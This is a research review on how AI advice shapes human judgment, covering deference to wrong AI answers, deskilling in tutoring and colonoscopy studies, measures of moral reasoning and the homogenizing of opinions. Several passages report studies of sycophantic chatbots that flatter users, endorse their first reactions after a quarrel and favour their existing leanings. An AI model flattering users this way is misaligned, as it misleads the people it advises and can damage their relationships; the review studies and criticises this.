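Sometimes it is best to withhold judgment. The employee does not know whether her friend had permission for the dinners, and until she finds out, "I'm not sure he did anything wrong" is the right answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether having an AI available makes people less likely to give such answers.

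The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and participants could decline any of them. The researchers picked details that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In later experiments, people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded participants of this before every question, people without AI declined to answer 41% of the questions, compared with 8% for people with it. The effect was much the same when advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI answered correctly 10% of the time, compared with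 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was wrong, sensible delegation cannot explain the result. The participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and someone who expects a source to be right has good reason to answer instead of declining. The experiments are better evidence of the harm this trust does when it is misplaced, because a fluent reply was enough to remove people's doubt about questions they could not answer.

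Nobody has repeated these experiments with moral questions. The effect could be weaker there, since people often have moral opinions before they ask, whereas few remember the color of a uniform. It could also do more harm, because the employee who becomes sure too soon may accuse an innocent man. Participants in the experiments lost only 10 cents for a wrong answer about a film.

### Cognitive surrender

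In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a tool a limited task, as people do with a calculator, while continuing to think about the problem. Their three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

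Participants could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points out of 100, although half its answers were wrong.

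In another experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. People can therefore become more careful with AI advice, but this remedy would be hard to apply to moral verdicts because no score shows whether they are right.

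A person who follows a wrong answer has not necessarily surrendered. The chatbot explained each answer, and some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. But the puzzles were short enough that a careful reader should have caught at least some of the mistakes, so an 80% rate suggests that many people did not check.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Experiments put advice in front of people who did not ask for it. Cheng and colleagues looked instead at what users request. They divided requests on personal matters into those that use the model as an oracle, an authority that settles the question, and those that leave the work to the user:

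| Task | Oracle | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Says what someone meant | Offers context or several readings |
| Judging right and wrong | Gives a verdict | Sets out competing considerations |
| Choosing what to do | Makes the decision | Suggests options or a place to start |
| Acting | Writes the message | Edits the user's draft |

The employee uses the chatbot as an oracle if she asks whether her friend is a thief, and as an alternative if she asks what someone might say in his defence.

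In 68,000 prompts from public collections, oracle requests became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger users made more of them. Cheng and colleagues also asked 52 people to share their chatbot histories, about 140,000 prompts, and found a similar rise. These people underestimated how often they used chatbots as oracles. When they saw the analysis, many were surprised and unhappy, and said they intended to use them this way less.

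Prompts do not show what people did with the replies. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" may read the answer and disagree, and people also ask friends such questions without intending to obey them. But the 52 volunteers' surprise suggests that many requests for verdicts come from a habit users have not thought about, which makes them less likely to weigh the answers carefully.

In a longer study of sycophantic AI, Cheng and colleagues analyzed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people and found that models biased towards a particular perspective led people to make more oracle requests.

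### Sycophantic advice after a quarrel

Suppose the employee has already called her friend a thief in front of the whole office. She asks the chatbot whether she went too far, and it replies that her anger was understandable and that honesty takes courage. In an experiment that Myra Cheng and others published in *Science* in 2026, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In their later paper on oracles, Cheng and colleagues add that such advice can make people more certain and more extreme in their views without their realizing it.

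Maier and colleagues criticize the *Science* study's finding that models are more sycophantic than people. The human replies came mostly from Reddit, where users expect an argument, so the comparison made models look worse. They avoided this problem in their own experiment by giving human and AI advisors the same task, and the AI was still much more sycophantic. The criticism doesn't apply to the *Science* study's result about apologies, which depends on how the advice affected the people who received it.

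People who say they are unwilling to apologize may still do so, and the donation study shows that conduct can stay the same even when opinions of an advisor vary a great deal. But sycophancy can cause harm without changing what people do. After a quarrel, the damage often comes from doing nothing, and a chatbot that approves of the user's first reaction makes doing nothing easier. A friend who shared the employee's doubts might have told her to apologize.

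The problem is also hard for users to notice. In the donation study, people who felt that their advisor agreed with them rated the advisor as less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI.

### Who defers most

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow its wrong answers. In their first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and made fewer mistakes when it was wrong. In an experiment with 520 people, Cheng and colleagues found that those who saw AI as warmer and more positive used it more as an oracle.

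These results come from puzzles and requests, so they may not show who defers most on moral questions. Trust is an especially doubtful predictor of deference, since participants in a study by Landes and colleagues followed advice from a program they had just rated as untrustworthy, probably because the advice itself looked reasonable.

Some evidence links religion to greater openness to AI advice, although one might expect religious people to reserve moral authority for God, scripture or clergy. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes research in which thinking about God made people more open to AI recommendations in general. For moral advice, Zheng, Liane Young, David DeSteno and colleagues found a modest link between religious practice and consulting chatbots. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in their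 two studies, so religious practice accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

Religious participants sought more advice from everyone, but they were also more inclined to regard chatbots as trusted moral authorities, which accounted for a smaller part of the link. A general respect for authority did not explain any of it once Zheng and colleagues accounted for the other factors. A shortage of people to ask did not explain it either, since the link was stronger among participants who had easier access to other advisors. The researchers measured how often people sought advice, not whether they followed it. Someone who also asks a priest, a sister and a friend can compare several opinions, and may be less likely to defer to the chatbot than someone who asks nobody else.

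## Whether people judge better or worse once the AI is gone

People may judge well or poorly without a chatbot, whether they deferred to its advice or weighed it carefully when they had it.

### Testing people after taking the AI away

To measure retained skill, researchers first test everyone without AI. They then let one group work with it while another works without it, and finally test everyone again without it. The effect on retained skill is the difference between the two groups' changes:

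Effect on retained skill = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

Suppose two groups both average 60 out of 100 on a first test of moral dilemmas. During practice, the group with a chatbot scores 80 and the comparison group, which has none, scores 62. On a final test, with new dilemmas and no chatbot, the chatbot group scores 58 and the comparison group 64. The effect of the chatbot is (58 − 60) − (64 − 60), or −6 points. Two of those points are a fall in the chatbot group's own score, which is deskilling in the strict sense. The other four are learning that the comparison group gained from practice and the chatbot group missed. Without the first test, researchers could not tell deskilling from missed learning.

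The practice scores give the wrong impression of who judges better without the chatbot. The 80 measures the person and the chatbot together, and someone who copied every answer without reading it would also score 80. The chess club players who could reveal the best move at any time showed the same reversal.

### A mathematics tutor that gave answers and one that gave hints

The clearest evidence comes from a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled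 a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. The second could also use a chat program built on GPT-4 and instructed to help solve the problem and do as the student asked. The third used the same model, instructed to ask for the student's own work first, give hints and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave this version the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

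| | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 out of 100 | 32 out of 100 |
| Answer-giving version, compared with books | +13.7 points | −5.4 points |
| Hint-giving version, compared with books | +36.1 points | −0.4 points |

In the exam, students who had used the answer-giving version scored 17% lower than those who had used books. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the book group, although they had scored more than twice as high in practice. From the practice scores alone, both programs would have looked successful.

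Students with the answer-giving version did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. So we should be somewhat suspicious when people say a moral advisor has sharpened their judgment.

The answer-giving version also lacked the teachers' solutions and was right only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have caused the harm. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems where it made many errors with problems where it made few. Faulty reasoning in its answers lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Simple arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, though students should have caught them more easily. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?" These findings suggest that students copied solutions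 without working through them.

Classes were randomly assigned to the programs, so the trial is strong evidence that the answer-giving version caused the lower exam scores. It provides little evidence about how long the harm lasts, since the exam came in the same session as the practice. The students were also still learning the material, so they probably learned less rather than losing a skill they already had. The hint-giving version had the right answer in its instructions and could steer students towards it. Nobody can write the correct solution to the expense case into a chatbot's instructions, so a moral advisor would have to ask its questions without that help.

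### Giving up sooner

More recent experiments remove the problem of wrong answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution. After about a dozen problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so a skip meant they had chosen not to try.

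In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which made the comparison group look more able.

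A second experiment fixed this problem with a short test before anyone had AI, and the difference shrank. Among 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. The AI users still skipped slightly more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Most people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group did worst afterwards:

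| How people used the AI | Final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% |
| Not at all | 89% |
| Comparison group, no AI | 77% |

This fits the Turkish result, but people chose how to use the AI. The groups had scored about the same on the first test, yet three easy fraction problems may not show who would make an effort. Someone who wants to finish quickly may ask the AI for answers and also skip problems later.

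Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the people with AI had probably either practiced less or lost patience with solving problems that the AI had just been solving for them. Liu, Christian and colleagues favor the second explanation, that people come to expect immediate answers. If it also holds for moral questions, the employee might still be able to think through her client's request to backdate an invoice but be less willing to.

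### Doctors on days without AI

Researchers need to study experts to find out whether people lose a skill they have had for years. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, who had an average of more than 27 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

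In the three months before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without the program. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Other things besides the AI program changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were somewhat different, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for every difference. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so rushed examinations may explain part of the fall.

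The result is harder to interpret because the doctors did no better with the program on than they had before they had it. On days when it was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, whereas the same device had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier randomized trial. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would weaken the case for deskilling, or the doctors may have looked less carefully even with the program on, which would strengthen it.

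A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
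|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed clearly better or worse than it had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who expects the program back tomorrow may pay less attention today, then recover once it is gone permanently. The Norwegian result is also only partly reassuring. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones took part for about two years on average, so ordinary improvement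 could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

These studies are still more relevant to moral judgment than the work on fractions, because finding an adenoma means noticing something that nobody has pointed out. The employee did the same when she noticed the dinner receipts. The Polish result suggests that if she worked with software that flagged suspicious claims, she might look less carefully when the software was off.

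### How researchers score moral reasoning

Researchers can check whether a doctor found an adenoma, but to study moral judgment they have to choose what to measure. Many use the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. It draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning develops from self-interest, through concern for approval and rules, to principles they could defend to anyone.

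The test presents several dilemmas. For each one, people say what the character should do, rate 12 considerations for importance and rank the top four. The first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The best-known score is the share of points that goes to considerations of principle:

P = 100 × (points for considerations of principle) / (10 × number of dilemmas)

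If the expense claims were one of the dilemmas, the employee might rank first whether excusing friends is fair to colleagues who file honest claims. She might rank her friend's likely anger second, the clerk's right not to take on someone else's risk third, and the staff handbook fourth. The first and third would count as principled, giving her six points out of ten, or a score of 60 on that dilemma.

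The test-taker's verdict does not affect the score, so the test doesn't need a correct answer to each dilemma. But the scoring is still not neutral, because it treats reasoning from general principles as more advanced. Someone who puts loyalty first after careful thought will score lower than someone who puts fairness first out of habit. The test also supplies the considerations, so test-takers only have to recognize a good reason, not think of one. And like any test with written dilemmas, it doesn't measure whether people notice moral problems or how they act.

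Chatbots make the problem of recognition worse. Their replies often mention fairness and the people a decision affects, and after months of this a user might pick out the principled statements because they sound familiar. The test includes impressive but meaningless statements to catch people who choose by sound. These would not catch someone who has learned which meaningful phrases to prefer but cannot apply them to a new case.

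Written answers are more demanding. *Human-in-the-loop semantic learning analytics for assessing moral-value reasoning*, a study of AI ethics teaching, used two written tasks that experts scored from 1 to 5, along with a multiple-choice test of knowledge and a questionnaire on which students rated their own moral awareness. The experts agreed well, with reliability of 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the same standard, but not that the standard was right. The questionnaire is the weakest of these measures because it relies on students' views of themselves, and the Turkish students judged their own learning poorly.

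### An hour of ethics with three chatbots

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an AI that trains moral judgment. Forty-five science and engineering undergraduates, in groups of three, spent about an hour discussing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. Three characters played by GPT-4o joined in. One stressed care for people at the margins, one duties and principles, and one practical solutions. A fourth AI chaired the discussion.

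The students first listed the people the lens might affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, and then discussed problems and solutions. One engineering student said that starting with the people affected was new to him because he usually went straight to the problem and the solution. The exercise resembles the questioning advisor's attempt to make the employee think of the clerk.

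The students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the session, using statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose sharply. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences.

Such large gains from an hour's discussion are a reason for doubt, because students who have just listed the people a product might harm will naturally agree that they can identify such people. For comparison, *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* found a difference of 0.75 between students who took a four-week ethics module and students who did not. That figure isn't directly comparable with the gains from the discussion, because it compares two groups rather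 than the same students before and after.

All 45 students used the system, so we cannot separate the AI's effect from that of the discussion. The students rated their human partners above all three AI characters for contribution, variety of ideas and influence. They also complained that the AI characters agreed with nearly everything and gave ideas without reasons. A group of three students with a good worksheet and no AI might have done as well. The second rating came straight after the session, so it does not show whether the students noticed more ethical problems a month later.

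### Trials of questioning chatbots

Other studies have comparison groups but test something other than moral judgment without AI. Chauhan and Dutt (2026), in *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups. One group asked a chatbot prepared questions about the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture that discusses duty and conscience, another read the same material on paper, and the third sat quietly. After seven minutes, everyone took a quiz. The chatbot users and the readers both did better than those who sat quietly, which is expected because only they had seen the material. The study does not test the Socratic proposal, because the chatbot answered questions instead of asking them and the quiz tested understanding of a text.

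In *Metacognitive training and AI-based Socratic scaffolding in pre-service teachers' reflective practice*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot that asked probing questions. They randomly divided 60 trainee teachers in China into four groups of 15. Two groups used the chatbot and two used ordinary digital tools. In each pair, one group also learned to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking, while the other had placebo training. Trained raters then scored the trainees' written reflections on teaching.

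Among the trainees who had learned to monitor their thinking, those with the chatbot scored 0.56 points higher than those with ordinary tools, but the chatbot made no difference for the other trainees. The chat records help to explain this, because trainees who had learned to monitor their thinking used 44% of their messages to do things like propose a hypothesis or check evidence, compared with 12% for the others. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 15 people, but the result supports Lara's worry that a Socratic advisor mainly helps people who already know how to examine their reasons.

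Studies of critical thinking more generally are also mixed. In *Toward sustainable aesthetic education*, a randomized trial with 63 students, the average score for inclination to think critically rose by 3.8 points among those who worked with generative AI and by 0.9 among the rest. Students can become more inclined to think critically without getting better at it. In *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness*, neither the trainee teachers who used AI without any structure for 11 weeks nor those in the ordinary course improved significantly in critical thinking. Nahar (2025) asked 14 business students about a chatbot that gave Socratic feedback on their drafts. They found it useful but preferred feedback from their tutors.

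| Study | People | Comparison | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 45 students | None | Self-rated ethical sensitivity | Straight after |
| Chauhan and Dutt | 60 people | Reading, or nothing | Quiz on a moral text | Straight after |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60 trainee teachers | Ordinary digital tools | Expert-rated written reflection | Before and after the program |
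| *Toward sustainable aesthetic education* | 63 students | Students without AI | Inclination to think critically | Before and after the program |

*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, a paper from August 2026, recommends Socratic dialogue for demanding tasks but calls the evidence for it preliminary. The evidence is weaker still for moral judgment, because no published trial appears to have compared an advisor that asks questions with one that gives answers and then tested people's moral judgment later without AI. This leaves almost untested both the prediction that Lara and Deckers' assistant would teach people to decide well alone and Vallor's prediction that relying on machines would make them worse at it.

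### A trial that would decide between them

A useful trial would recruit people who already ask chatbots for personal advice and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. The first group would use an advisor that gives a verdict with reasons. The second would use the same model, instructed to ask users questions and never give a verdict. The third would take their moral questions wherever they did before they used chatbots.

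The trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 15.7 / d²

The study of the Bhagavad Gita chatbot had 20 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The second fractions experiment found a difference of 0.2. Researchers would need almost 400 people per group to detect a difference that small, or about 1,200 across three groups.

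Participants would first judge a set of cases without AI and explain their answers in writing. Each later test would use new cases. Raters with different moral priorities would check the explanations for factual mistakes, people the writer had overlooked, and reasons the writer would not apply to someone she disliked. The raters would not know which group each writer was in. Participants would also do a routine task with a moral problem hidden in it, and face at least one choice that cost them real money.

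The colonoscopy studies suggest testing people twice, first on a day without AI while they still use it regularly, and again some months after they stop. A drop only in the first test would point to a lapse of attention, while a drop in both would point to lost skill.

Two details of earlier trials are worth copying. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a comparison between a structured Socratic chatbot for student essays and a plainer tutoring chatbot. Neither would write the essay, so a difference between them could not come from one refusing to do the work. Students heard both described only as "the chatbot", which kept them from guessing which one the researchers hoped would do better. A moral trial could add a fourth group with an advisor that supplies facts but neither questions nor verdicts. Bastani and colleagues counted every student in their originally assigned group, whether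 or not the program worked that day. This would be vital in a moral trial, because many people would abandon an advisor that kept questioning them. Excluding them would leave users who enjoy examining their reasons, and the questioning advisor would look better than it is.

*Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* describes a smaller planned trial of this kind outside ethics, with about 80 trainee biology teachers in Germany. One course will use a Socratic tutor for a semester and another will use an ordinary chatbot. The researchers will test whether students can write good research questions about unfamiliar topics. Individual students will not be randomly assigned to the courses, so differences between the courses could affect the result.

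Vallor and Lara could both be right. People with the answer-giving advisor might end up judging worse than they did at the start, while people with the questioning advisor might end up judging better than those who used neither. The two views differ on what happens to people after months of questioning. Lara expects them to ask themselves the same questions when they are alone. But the advisor has been choosing the questions, so a critic could expect them to get worse at thinking of their own. To test this, researchers could describe the padded expense claims without prompting and see who asks about the clerk.

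If the group questioned by a chatbot only matched the group without one, as the students given hints matched those with books, questioning would be safer than giving answers but not yet a way to improve people's judgment.

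## Whether AI advice makes moral judgments more alike

Even if an advisor makes each person a better judge, something may be lost when thousands of people ask it the same question and reach the same view. Professional Go players improved while their corner patterns became more alike. Moral judgments could also become more alike, either because many people consult the same few models or because they consult different models that give similar answers.

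AI advice could make moral judgments more alike simply because so many people use the same model. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that offering the same completions to millions of people gives them a shared set of ideas to think with. A model can have this effect without arguing for anything. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries in reply to simple history questions can shift readers' social and political opinions. Lyu and colleagues found that if a developer builds a moral theory into a model, users tend to move towards it.

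A model that everyone uses can still give different people different answers. A sycophantic chatbot might tell the employee that loyalty matters most and tell a stricter colleague that honesty does, leaving their disagreement in place.

### Different models, similar answers

If the second route is real, the employee cannot get a fresh view just by switching chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

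Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a subject. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity even when the answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original figures suggested. Neither study compared the models with people, which matters for the original study's main example, in which most models compared time to a river, because people have done the same since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

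*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by five models with 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates. Within each debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life. Editors presumably invite writers who will disagree, which exaggerates the gap but probably doesn't explain all of it.

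The same narrowing appears in moral verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with Reddit users on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The models matched people well when people agreed with one another. When people split almost evenly, even the best models often repeated the same verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' total and 5.5% of people's.

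Suppose 60% of people think it is acceptable for the employee to keep quiet and 40% think it is not. A model that always says it is acceptable would score perfectly on a test of agreement with the majority, but nobody who consulted it would hear the minority's view.

Models may also agree about reasons more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and three leading models judge 500 short cases. Pairs of models gave the same verdict only slightly more often than pairs of people did (91% of the time, compared with 88%). The people and models also chose from ten moral principles to explain why an action was wrong. Pairs of models shared about 69% of the principles that either one chose, while pairs of people shared 42%. AI advice could therefore narrow the reasons people give for their verdicts even if it barely changes the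 verdicts themselves.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different providers gave different weights to basic moral concerns such as loyalty. However, most gave more weight than American adults do to concerns that liberals stress, and less to those that conservatives stress. The sample was small, but the results suggest that switching providers changes the emphasis of the advice without covering the range of views in the population.

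### What happens to people's work and opinions

Similar advice makes people more alike only if they use it. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment that gave some writers story ideas from an LLM. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to start with. But the stories were more similar to one another than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains while readers as a group get less variety.

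*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in short essays by 247 people. Those with one AI assistant wrote better essays, and the average similarity of their ideas rose from 0.735 to 0.748, a small but statistically significant increase. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness, and heavy use of an LLM raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9%. But people can write a neutral essay without being neutral themselves, so these experiments are better evidence about what people write than about what they believe.

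Two larger experiments measured people's own choices and opinions, with different results. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, some of them moral, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and, before some decisions, talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. This effect did not differ significantly between moral decisions and others.

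The result surprised experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people's views further apart. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, but the opposing arguments apparently still had an effect. A version instructed to be more supportive brought people's views together less, which fits the idea that sycophancy preserves disagreement.

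*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no such convergence when 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six models. The standard deviation of their opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1. This was not clearly more than in a control group that talked to a chatbot about travel, so the policy conversations may not have affected the spread. The six models also moved people's opinions in much the same way, which is some evidence for the second route.

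Hewitt and colleagues compared these results with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. In those polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13, so talking to other people made opinions more alike than talking to chatbots did.

The two experiments' results may differ because of what they asked. Many people have had opinions about taxes and voting for years, but few have a settled view on how much of $3 a stranger should get. If so, advice would make people's judgments converge most on questions they have not thought about before, including many personal dilemmas. Both experiments involved only short conversations. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions and found that a neutral LLM moved like-minded groups away from extreme positions. Nobody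 has measured how much years of AI advice change the variety of moral views in a real population.

### How better individuals can make a worse majority

Suppose 101 people vote on a moral question that has a right answer. Each judges independently and is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98, adding up k = 51 to 101

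Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The majority does so much better than its members because their mistakes mostly cancel out, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

Now suppose that everyone follows one advisor that is right 80% of the time. Each person does better than before, but they all get the same questions wrong, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. Its error rate rises from one question in 50 to one in five.

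| How the 101 people judge | Average person right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 98% |
| 21 follow one advisor, 80 judge alone | 64% | 86% |
| All follow one advisor | 80% | 80% |
| Split evenly among five independent advisors | 80% | 94% |
| Each follows a separate, independent advisor | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Alone, with a shared prejudice on some questions | 60% | 80% |

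Most of the harm to the majority's decisions occurs even if only a fifth of the voters share an advisor. When that advisor is wrong, they vote as a bloc, and the others have to outvote them. The last two rows show that the harm comes from shared mistakes, whether or not an AI is involved. If each voter had a separate advisor and the advisors erred independently, advice would help the majority as well as the individuals.

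The first row assumes that people's errors are independent, which is seldom true of moral judgment. The last row assumes that a common prejudice makes each person right only 40% of the time on one question in five, and 65% of the time on the rest. The average person is still right 60% of the time. But the majority is nearly always wrong where the prejudice applies, so overall it is right about 80% of the time, no more often than the advisor. People who grew up with the same customs and read the same news are probably closer to this case than to the first, so AI advice would reduce their majority's accuracy by less than it would in the first row, where the majority is right 98% of the time.

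The calculation also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the employee's friend had permission for the dinners has one. How much loyalty should count may not have one, and if it doesn't, the figures do not apply to that question and any objection to uniformity has to rest on something else. The majority's accuracy also matters only where people combine their judgments, as juries, ethics committees and voters do. The employee decides alone, and the clerk is better off if she is right 80% of the time.

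### Dissent and welcome agreement

A vote can cancel out scattered mistakes but not a mistake that most people share. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that correcting shared mistakes takes dissent, because people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and discussion needs someone who disagrees. An unpopular opinion may be true, or it may contain a part of the truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view, which becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

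Mill feared that social pressure, as well as censorship, would suppress dissent. AI advice could reduce dissent without either, because people who would have reached an unusual view on their own may get a sensible, ordinary one first. If an early critic of slavery had consulted an advisor that gave her the ordinary view of her time, she might have doubted herself.

Yet some disagreement is just error, and removing it is an improvement. If 40 of the employee's colleagues think client dinners need no approval because they have not read the staff handbook, a chatbot that corrects all 40 makes them more alike and better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this benefit on tasks with a correct answer, where the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. They could not check whether the moral choices improved too.

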